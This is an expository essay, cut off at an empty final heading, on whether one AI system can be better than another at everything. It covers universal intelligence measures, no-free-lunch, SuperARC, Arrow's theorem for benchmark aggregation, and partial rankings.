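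Suppose that system A earns the full reward in environment X and nothing in environment Y, that B does the opposite, and that they do equally well everywhere else. On one machine, the shortest program for X is 5 bits long and the shortest for Y is 8 bits. These two environments contribute 1/32 to A's score and 1/256 to B's, so A is ahead. On another machine, which is also a valid choice, the programs are 9 bits for X and 6 bits for Y. The contributions are now 1/512 for A and 1/64 for B, so B is ahead.

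Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people chose simple machines.

### Leike and Hutter's bad machines

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect could be by studying AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had invented. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine, though no real computer could run it.

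In a simple example, close to the constructions in their proofs, an environment gives full reward as long as the agent does nothing, and no reward ever again once the agent does something. Suppose we choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that never does anything then scores at least 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. An AIXI designed for an ordinary reference machine scores at most 0.001 if it starts by doing something.

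Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a program can follow (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. For every AIXI, there is also a reference machine on which it scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

A bad machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that seems normal while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from that policy. AIXI never finds out whether the threat is real, because testing it looks too dangerous. Leike and Hutter call a set of weights that favors this environment a "dogmatic prior". With such a prior, AIXI can end up predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right.

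Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine is. Giving one environment 99.9% of the weight has about the same effect as making every other environment's program 10 bits longer, which is little more than one letter of ordinary text. A bad machine can therefore imitate an ordinary one with a very short translation program. The translation in the other direction is also short if the favoured policy is as simple as doing nothing. In any case, the length of a program depends on the machine it is written for, so judging machines by the length of their translations requires choosing a machine first. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to identify natural machines by how easily others can simulate them, which failed because the stable distribution over machines that he was looking for doesn't exist.

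Some choices of weights may still be better than others. If A scored higher than B on every machine that anyone had a serious reason to propose, that would be impressive. But the result would apply only to those machines, and people would still have to agree on which reasons were serious.

### Why neither of two systems dominates the other

Dominance doesn't depend on weights, but it can't rank agents over all computable environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent dominates it. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal over these environments, including doing nothing. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

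The proof depends on the moment when two agents first act differently. Suppose A and B behave identically for 40 exchanges, and then A answers "yes" where B answers "no". Someone could write an environment that repeats those 40 exchanges, then gives the full reward forever after a "yes" and nothing after any other answer. A does better in that environment, but B does better in one that rewards only a "no", so neither dominates the other. If the two agents never act differently in any situation, they get the same rewards everywhere, so neither dominates in that case either.

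Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they favor a policy over any rival. A buddy environment only has to store a short history and check one answer, so excluding complicated environments would not remove it.

If "everything" means every computable environment, no AI system is better than another at everything, however large the gap between them. Even an excellent medical adviser is not better at everything than a program that always prints the letter "q", because some environment rewards only printing "q". This is a stronger objection than the problem of induction, which only prevents us from proving that one system is better at everything.

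Nobody cares about that environment, and few people who say that one system is better at everything mean to include it. The theorem leaves open whether one system could beat another in every domain of interest, such as law and nursing. But anyone who claims this has to say which environments are of interest, and a universal measure was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

The environments that matter most to us are those on Earth, and a system designed for them can do better there than one with a higher universal score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car. Its driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but anyone would rather have it drive them, because it starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads.

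### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. According to one of them, if every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs they have not yet seen.

The smallest useful example has two inputs and two possible outputs, 0 and 1, which allows four rules for assigning outputs to inputs. A learner sees the output for input 1 and has to predict the output for input 2. One learner always predicts the same output, and another always predicts the other one.

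| Output for input 1 (seen) | Output for input 2 (hidden) | Predicts "same" | Predicts "change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for two of the four rules. So is any other learner, whether it always predicts 0 or chooses in some more elaborate way. More inputs don't help, because whatever outputs a learner has seen, half of the rules that fit them give 0 for the next input and half give 1.

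The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. A uniform draw nearly always produces noise. For example, fewer than one in 1,000 of all possible lists of 1,000 bits can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the list itself. Legg and Hutter defend their own measure this way, since it gives simple environments more weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, add that real data have much shorter descriptions than random data would, and that neural networks also tend to favour simple patterns.

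The reply is good, but it supports only claims about averages. Suppose the two rules with equal outputs each have a 40% chance of turning up, and the other two have a 10% chance each. The learner that predicts "same" is then right 80% of the time, and the one that predicts "change" only 20%. So one learner can be better than another on average in a world with regularities, but the learner that predicts "change" still wins under two of the four rules.

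The reply also does little to distinguish the leading AI systems from one another. They have all learned from large amounts of real data, and if neural networks in general favour simple patterns, all of these systems do. The structure of the world helps explain why a single system can be good at both law and chemistry, but it gives no reason to expect one company's system to be better than another's at both.

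*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites no-free-lunch to argue that strong ability at everything computable is not a feasible goal. But the theorem assumes equal weights, which the Legg-Hutter measure doesn't use, so it doesn't apply to that measure. The paper makes a better argument from limited resources, which is that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but learning arithmetic also helps with accounting and physics, so the tenth task may take far less energy to learn than the first. Experiments are needed to find out how much different tasks have in common.

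### Tests made from random programs

Several researchers have tried to turn the universal measure into a practical test. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, people or programs complete sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m. A harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, continues with g because it interleaves two sequences. The test measures each sequence's complexity using the running time as well as the length of a program that generates it, which makes the calculation possible. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test. Their main criticism was that the C-Test requires only predictions, while success in the world also requires acting on them.

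In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test intended to suit any agent, even extraterrestrial life. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a working test of a similar kind, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A computer generates a large sample of random programs in a tiny language whose standard version has eight instructions. Each program serves as an environment, and an agent's AIQ is its average reward across the sample.

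The test needs no explicit weights, because a program one bit longer is half as likely to be drawn. Some programs might run forever, so Legg and Veness allow each one 1,000 steps of computation per turn and discard those that need more. About 90% of the programs stay within the limit. The test reverses the sign of every reward in half of the trials, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

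These methods make the score possible to estimate, but it still depends on the reference machine. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would fill the test with environments involving lists, while one resembling Prolog, which is built around logical rules, would favour logic. The very simple machine they chose emphasises small abstract puzzles, rather like those in some IQ tests. A high AIQ is therefore evidence of skill at such puzzles, but little evidence of skill in law or nursing.

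They also considered using a complicated machine that resembled the real world, so that each challenge would appear in the test about as often as it does in life. They judged this much harder to develop, and it would again require choosing a task distribution.

### SuperARC

In *Nature Communications*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) present the most recent test in this tradition, *SuperARC*, as "a test for artificial superintelligence" based on compression and prediction. They argue that it avoids human bias because it relies on the mathematics of program length instead of questions that people have written.

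In one experiment, three forecasting models predicted the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple pattern, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached 50%, no better than guessing. In other experiments, chatbots wrote formulas or code to reproduce sequences of whole numbers. Their answers became less accurate as the sequences became more complex, and many of the correct programs simply printed the sequence.

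The main ranking comes from a task in which language models had to find a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: correct formulas that captured some pattern, correct answers that only listed the positions of the ones, correct answers that copied the sequence, and wrong answers. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers in the three correct groups, and each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the answers in that group compress the sequences. A model that answers every item correctly by listing positions can't score more than 0.1, and one that copies every sequence can't score more than 0.01.

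| System | Pattern found | Positions listed | Copied | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI and the researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| Gemini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

The scoring rule accounts for much of this ranking. Claude 3.5 got 80% of the items wrong and still scored about four times as much as Gemini, which got none wrong. A rule that counted correct answers would have put Gemini level with ChatGPT-4.5, far ahead of Claude 3.5. Rewarding patterns over copying has good reasons behind it, but a sequence with no pattern has no description much shorter than itself. According to the theory behind the test, copying such a sequence is about the best anyone can do, yet the rule takes away at least 99% of the marks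 for doing so.

The perfect score in the top row is not an ordinary test result, because nobody can run AIXI, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that their own method "would achieve" perfect scores. Their method looks up short sequences in a precomputed table of the outputs of a very large number of small programs, and splits longer sequences into blocks that it can look up. It may be a sensible reference point, but because it also supplies the measure of complexity in the scoring formula, its lead over the language models is not independent evidence that it is more intelligent.

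Of the 28 language models in the full table, 15 gave no correct answers, including recent ones such as ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning. This is possible, but copying the sequence would have counted as correct, and these models can very likely copy a short string of zeros and ones. They may have tried to find real formulas and failed, or understood the very brief prompt differently. A second experiment with a clearer prompt could help decide between these explanations.

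The argument for a connection with superintelligence starts from the sound mathematical result that good prediction and good compression are equivalent. A system that always gives a 90% probability to the bit that comes next can store 1,000 bits in about 152, because each correct prediction leaves less to record. Conversely, a system that can compress data must have found some regularity that also helps it predict. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim it follows that optimal compression "subsumes any other task" that one could turn into an algorithm.

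Even if that is true of optimal compression, no real system can compress optimally in general. Real systems compress some kinds of data better than others, so one may do better on photographs and another on legal documents. A ranking on short binary sequences may not hold for either. Predicting well is also different from acting well, as Legg and Hutter said of the C-Test. They also doubted that a powerful text compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They noted that a young child knows a lot about getting around in the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

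Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that a system could in theory excel at SuperARC while completely lacking social intelligence and common sense, and that the test doesn't cover everything we might want from an intelligent system. So a perfect score wouldn't be enough to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The experiments do provide some evidence that these language models, with these prompts, seldom found concise rules for unfamiliar binary sequences.

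### Whether people are general

Another objection to universal measures is that even people, the usual model of general intelligence, may not be general. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that evolution specialised us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we overlook our limits because we can't perceive them. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that are not especially hard to write play much better.

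Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have reportedly replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in all computable environments, and nobody claims that people have it. General intelligence is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis and Musk think the human brain has this ability.

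The distinction is useful, but we can't use general intelligence in this sense to rank systems. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out the steps of any program by hand, and a cheap laptop with enough extra memory could run any program too. By this standard, the laptop would be as general as a person or the largest data centre.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but the fraction is not very informative. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow about 10^308 different rules for a yes-or-no output. Nearly all of these rules are patternless, and a person who can't learn them is missing very little. Counting all the rules equally repeats the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems. The chess example is more informative, because people care about chess and have tried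 very hard to master it.

Rankings may also differ between the two kinds of intelligence. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very highly on their measure compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. If so, a machine could have more universal intelligence than a person and still be worse at most of what people do.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping generality as a goal and aiming for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do and to fill gaps in human ability. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's view of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Speed of learning is easier to test than ability at everything, but people would still have to agree on which tasks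 are important.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether intelligence is one thing. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish realists, who believe in a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree, from pluralists, who believe in many capacities with no common scale. Oldenburg et al. point out that the Legg-Hutter formula assumes the realist view when it adds up rewards from different environments.

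One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that navigates by landmarks would do much better. We can find out which animal does better in each place without settling what intelligence is. But to say which navigates better overall, we would have to decide how much a desert counts compared with a forest, and the length of the program needed to simulate each environment seems a poor basis for deciding that.

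## Turning scores from many domains into one ranking

Dominance rarely determines which of two systems ranks higher, so most benchmark makers use an aggregation rule, usually the average, to turn many scores into one score or ranking. Different rules can put different systems first, even when every score is exact.

### Five domains and five rules

Suppose A and B, the two invented systems from earlier, take a test in a fifth domain, nursing. A scores 20 and B scores 50.

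| System | Law | Chess | Chemistry | Translation | Nursing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 62 |

A averaged 70 across four domains, and B averaged 65. With five domains, B leads by 62 to 60, although neither system has changed. Researchers call this dependence on the choice of tasks the benchmark lottery.

The ranking also depends on what we do with the ten scores once we have them:

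| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 62 | B |
| Median (the middle score) | 70 | 60 | A |
| Number of domains led | 3 | 2 | A |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 52.6 | 61.5 | B |
| Lowest score | 20 | 50 | B |

Each of these rules is reasonable for some purpose. A firm that needs one system for all five jobs, and would be harmed most by the system's worst work, has good reason to compare the lowest scores. Someone who wants to know which system usually does better might count the domains in which each one scores higher.

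The choice of rule also changes rankings based on real scores. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, and to its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Both leaderboards include a human baseline, the score of people who did the same tasks. On GLUE, people came 15th by average score. They came second under the plurality rule, which counts the tasks on which a system comes first, and under the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. On SuperGLUE, people came first under both of these rules and under the Copeland rule, which counts the rivals that a system beats on more tasks than it loses, and subtracts the rivals that beat it.

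So whether machines had overtaken people on these benchmarks depended partly on the rule used to combine the scores. The voting rules aren't necessarily better than the average. Plurality, for example, tends to reward a competitor that is unlike the rest. Many of the machines on these leaderboards were similar, and they may have split the first places on the tasks that suited them, leaving people with less competition on the other tasks.

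### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

If the rule matters this much, it would help to have one that everybody could accept. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tasks as voters and AI models as candidates. It applies to what they call ordinal benchmarks, which use only the order of the models on each task and ignore the size of the gaps. The conditions are these:

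- No dictator: no single task fixes the final order whatever happens on the others.
- Unanimity: a model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on which other models are in the ranking.
- Universality: the rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of results.

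The full proof is long, but there is a short one for three tasks if we also require the rule to treat all tasks alike and all models alike. Suppose the three tasks rank models A, B and C in these orders: ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Independence means the rule must decide each pair from its two-to-one result alone, and equal treatment means it must decide all three pairs the same way.

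Suppose models A, B and C finish in the order ABC on one task, BCA on a second and CAB on a third. If the model with two wins in each pair ranks higher, A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A, which is a circle. If the model with one win ranks higher, the circle runs the other way. That leaves counting every two-to-one result as a tie. But suppose the orders are ABC, ACB and BAC. A and B are then tied, and so are B and C, so all three should be level. Yet A beats C on all three tasks, so unanimity requires A to rank above C. Arrow's result is stronger because it also covers rules that give some tasks more influence than others, as long as no single task always determines the ranking.

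Such circles are called majority cycles, or Condorcet cycles after the French mathematician who described them in 1785. Benchmark makers usually avoid them by giving up independence. Their most common ordinal rule is the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks. HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford University, used this rule for the leaderboards that Zhang and Hardt examined.

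Zhang and Hardt show what goes wrong with an example of nine tasks, on which three models, and later a fourth, finish in these orders:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, for ten wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, also for ten wins. Model 3 has seven wins. Models 1 and 2 tie for first place, each with a win rate of 10/27 by Zhang and Hardt's formula.

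Adding model 4 breaks the tie between models 1 and 2, even though models 1, 2 and 3 compare with one another exactly as before on every task. Model 1 beats model 4 on six tasks and model 2 beats it on all nine, so model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16. Model 4 finishes third with ten wins, and model 3 is last with nine. (Zhang and Hardt print a win rate of 17/36 for model 1, but their rankings give 16/36. The order is the same either way.)

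Since model 4 is worse than model 2 on every task, a company could exploit this rule by entering a slightly weaker copy of its own model. Deciding each pair by a majority of tasks would prevent this, but it wouldn't produce a ranking here, because model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

### Why averages escape the theorem

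A model's average depends only on its own scores, so adding a new model can't change the order of two others. Rofin and colleagues tested this on GLUE by starting with two random systems, adding the rest one at a time, and counting how often the original pair changed order. Over 50 repetitions, the pair never changed order under the average. It did so about three times per repetition under the Copeland rule and about eight times under the Borda rule, which gives the same ranking as the mean win rate when there are no ties. Perhaps for this reason, not every HELM leaderboard relies on win rates. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, identifies the leading system in its Arabic results by mean score.

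Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, because they use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But this helps only if a point is worth the same in every domain. Suppose we replace the two chess scores, 80 and 70, with chess ratings of 2,800 and 2,700. The averages over the five domains become 604 for A and 588 for B, so A is ahead again, and chess almost decides the ranking by itself. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with a large scale can come close to being a dictator in this way.

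Scoring every domain out of 100 removes the most obvious distortion, but a point may still be much easier to gain in one domain than in another. A system that goes from 98 to 99 halves its errors, while one that goes from 50 to 51 removes one error in fifty, and an average counts the two gains equally. Rofin and colleagues also question whether strength in one domain should make up for weakness in another, as it does in an average.

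Weighting the domains is a partial answer, but the choice of weights can decide the winner. For each of 22 systems on SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues searched for weights that would let it beat or tie with every rival in a weighted majority vote. They found such weights for 10 of the systems. Google's T5, for example, wins if two of the tasks have half of the weight each and the others have none. No weights would work for the other 12 systems.

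A ranking can also give some measures extra weight unintentionally. In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on accuracy, computing cost and social bias. DeBERTa ranked first on accuracy. When they combined all the measures with the Borda rule, smaller and faster models did best, mainly because every task had four measures of cost. Cost therefore mattered most, though nobody had decided that it should. When they ranked the models within each group of measures first and then combined the three rankings, ALBERT came first. Splitting one domain into five would likewise give that domain more weight.

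One response is to let users decide. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalizes a scheme in which each user chooses the weights for a comparison. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* starts from the possibility that no single notion of quality represents what different users want. In its simulations, a standard way of ranking chatbots from users' votes could leave a large group of users preferring some lower-ranked model to every model near the top. Both approaches seem sensible for someone choosing a product, but adopting either means giving up the idea that one system is simply the best.

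Rules also differ in how well they resist cheating. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place overall, assuming that training on a task's own data takes the model to the top of that task. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median over 4,507 models was 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under the average and 12 under pairwise majority. The mean win rate therefore gives the best protection of the three against this kind of cheating. However, a weak extra model can upset it, and the calculation doesn't cover cheating by adding weak copies.

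### Varied benchmarks and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often problems arise in practice, so Zhang and Hardt re-analysed seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. The data come from leaderboards of 2024 or earlier, with older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but the models' age matters less for a question about how benchmarks behave.

They measured two things. Diversity is the extent to which tasks disagree about the order of the models. It is 0 if every task gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders agree no better than random ones. The formula is

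diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

for n tasks and m models. To find S, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, take the difference between each total and the average total, and sum the squares of these differences. In the nine-task example with three models, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the diversity is about 0.96.

Sensitivity is how much the final ranking can change when nothing relevant has changed. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if random answers replaced some of the correct answers in a task's marking key. This pulls every model's score towards the level of guessing, so the gaps shrink but the order on that task stays the same. In the original four-domain example, A led by 20 points in law and 10 each in chess and chemistry, and B led by 20 in translation. If half of the key is random in the first three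 domains, A's leads shrink to 10, 5 and 5, which add up to B's 20, so the two systems tie. Giving translation 40% of the weight also produced a tie. In effect, this tests how much the ranking depends on the weights.

For benchmarks that combine ranks, they took the top fifth of the models and looked for the selection of other models that would most change their order. They measured the change both as the share of pairs of top models that swapped places and as the largest move by any one of them.

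The more diverse benchmarks were also the more sensitive ones:

| Type of benchmark | Correlation of diversity with share of pairs swapped | Correlation of diversity with largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that average scores | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Eleven that combine ranks | 0.61 | 0.50 |

OpenLLM, a leaderboard for freely available models, was among the most diverse. Its six tasks included mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning.

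| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | about 85 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | about 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | about 9 places |

These results come from a deliberate search for the worst case, which could make 99% of a task's marking key random, or in some cases more. Most people would say that such a task had been ruined, even though in theory the order of the models on it is unchanged. With at least half of every key intact, the OpenLLM ranking changed less but still substantially, as 13% of pairs swapped and one model moved about 45 places.

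Zhang and Hardt's correlations may be inflated. Their graphs include artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which lie near opposite ends by design. They fitted their trend lines to all the points, and if they included the artificial points in the correlations too, that would have raised them. The ordinal results rest on small groups of models. Seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was five models, and a "largest move" of 0.5 was a move of two places.

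Still, the direction of the result is unsurprising. If all tasks put the models in the same order, any sensible rule will reproduce that order, whatever the weights. The more the order differs between tasks, the more the final ranking depends on the rule. This is awkward for anyone who wants to show that one system is better at everything, because that requires a benchmark with very different domains.

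Sometimes the rule for combining scores hardly matters. *ScoringBench* (2026) compares 51 models that make predictions from tables of data. It ranks them by two methods, one based on ranks and the other on standardised scores, and the two rankings correlate at about 0.97 to 0.99 on a range of accuracy measures. This agreement is not very surprising, because all the models do one kind of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single number, depends on similar agreement across much more varied tests.

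### Rankings with enough structure

Universality is the easiest of Arrow's conditions to question. It requires a rule to work for every possible combination of results, but real results may never form the combinations that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) explores this idea. Its voters are different measurements of the same test, such as accuracy and speed, rather than different domains. The data are HELM's results for models from 2024 or earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

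They begin by showing that the trouble is real. In formal logic, three models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Finding one is easy, because they searched about 30,000 combinations for each subject, covering every set of three models out of 22 and every set of three measurements out of six.

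They also ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on speed. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth.

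However, cycles can't occur if the rankings have the right structure. Gordienko and colleagues describe three kinds, drawing on older work in voting theory for the first two:

- Single-peaked: we can place the models along a line so that each measurement has one favourite, and of any two models on the same side of the favourite, the nearer one does better.
- Group-separable: we can split any set of three or more models into two groups so that every measurement puts one whole group above the other, though not always the same one.
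- Distance-restricted: any two measurements disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

With three or more measurements, each of these is enough for pairwise majority to give a consistent ranking and meet all of Arrow's conditions except universality. The first two kinds also require an odd number of measurements.

In the single-peaked case, if the top-ranked model for each measurement is marked on the line, the model at the middle mark beats every other model on a majority of measurements. A model to its left loses to it on every measurement whose top-ranked model is the middle one or lies further right, and these measurements are a majority. The same reasoning applies to a model on its right. In the MMLU subject of human ageing, a later version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time, and an earlier GPT-4 on length. The earlier GPT-4 lay in the middle and beat each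 of the other two on two of the three measurements.

To find out how common such structure is, Gordienko and colleagues tried 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measurements, or 3,486 combinations. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three conditions held in all 57 subjects. Results were single-peaked in every subject in 411 of the 415 combinations that measured only accuracy, but that share fell to 33% when the measurements included speed or length. The four accuracy measurements were almost the same, since they differed only in how strictly they treated formatting and extra text.

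Most of the sets were also small, with three to five models. With three measurements, the results for an individual subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models but only 23% of the time for nine, and a real leaderboard may have hundreds of models.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so majority voting can give a consistent ranking without them. It did so for 93.7% of all the individual subjects and combinations, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. The researchers also compared seven methods on 80 OpenML datasets, using accuracy and two measures of computing time. Only four datasets met any of the conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. On another 21, one method beat all the others, although there was a cycle or a tie among the rest.

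This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Arrow's theorem to mean that sensible rankings are impossible, but it doesn't show that we can rank systems across domains. Accuracy, time and length in formal logic all measure the same work, while law, chess and nursing are different kinds of work. The theorems cover only the step from several measurements to a ranking for each subject. Gordienko and colleagues combine the 57 subject rankings using another rule, meant to find the most representative ranking, and they don't prove that this rule satisfies independence.

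The same conditions could hold if we treat domains as voters. Suppose we could line up AI systems from the most mathematical to the most literary, and the scores in each domain rose to a single peak along that line and fell away on either side. Majority voting over an odd number of domains would then give a consistent ranking, but it would still place some systems above others that score higher in particular domains.

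### Leaving some systems unranked

Where majority voting fails, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. A more general approach is to use a partial order, which ranks some systems above others but leaves some pairs unranked.

Suppose a third system, C, scores 60, 60, 50, 35 and 15 in the five domains. A and B both beat C in every domain, so both rank above it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so they stay unranked relative to each other. This partial order doesn't depend on how the domains are weighted.

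Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, use this approach to compare three methods for training neural networks. On each of eight problems, one method ranks above another only if it is better on at least one of two criteria, performance and speed, and no worse on the other. Rodemann and Blocher then calculate how typical each of the eight resulting partial orders is of the whole set, instead of merging them. The least typical order came from training a network to predict the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest method beat two refinements of it. An average would have hidden this exception. The benchmark's makers might learn something about the problem from it, or a user with a similar problem might decide to try the simplest method.

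Stochastic dominance can rank more pairs. A has stochastic dominance over B if, at every possible pass mark, A passes in at least as large a share of domains as B, and in a larger share at one or more pass marks. Suppose A scores 90 in law and 50 in nursing, while B scores 40 in law and 80 in nursing. From highest to lowest, A's scores are 90 and 50 and B's are 80 and 40, so A has stochastic dominance. Anyone who values higher scores and will face one of the two domains at random should choose A, however much each extra point matters to them. But B is much better at nursing. Stochastic dominance can't show that A is better in every domain, because it ignores which domain each score came from. It also requires scores that are comparable between domains.

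Even this weaker test doesn't rank A and B in the table of five domains. B scores at least 50 in all five domains and A in only three, but A scores at least 80 in two domains and B in none.

Other versions of the method handle several measurements at once. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) uses several criteria and many datasets to order programs that sort cases into classes, and tests whether the differences between the programs could be due to chance. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024), Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues developed a test for language models that accounts for how the measurements depend on one another. The test checks for "almost" dominance, which allows small violations, because strict dominance over several measurements is hard to achieve.

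A partial order may rank very few pairs of systems. If two systems were evenly matched and each domain were an independent coin toss, the chance that one of them would lead in every domain would be about 6% with five domains and about one in 500,000 with 20. Real systems are often far from evenly matched, and a system that leads in one domain may be more likely to lead in the next, so one system should lead in every domain more often than this.

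## Experiments that change the tasks or the opponent

A leaderboard shows how systems did on one set of tasks. Researchers can check whether the leader would stay ahead on another set by keeping the systems fixed and changing the test. Zhang and Hardt changed the answer keys and the list of competitors. Others have dropped some of the tasks, changed the scoring, or trained a new opponent to look for the leader's weaknesses.

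### Choosing different tasks

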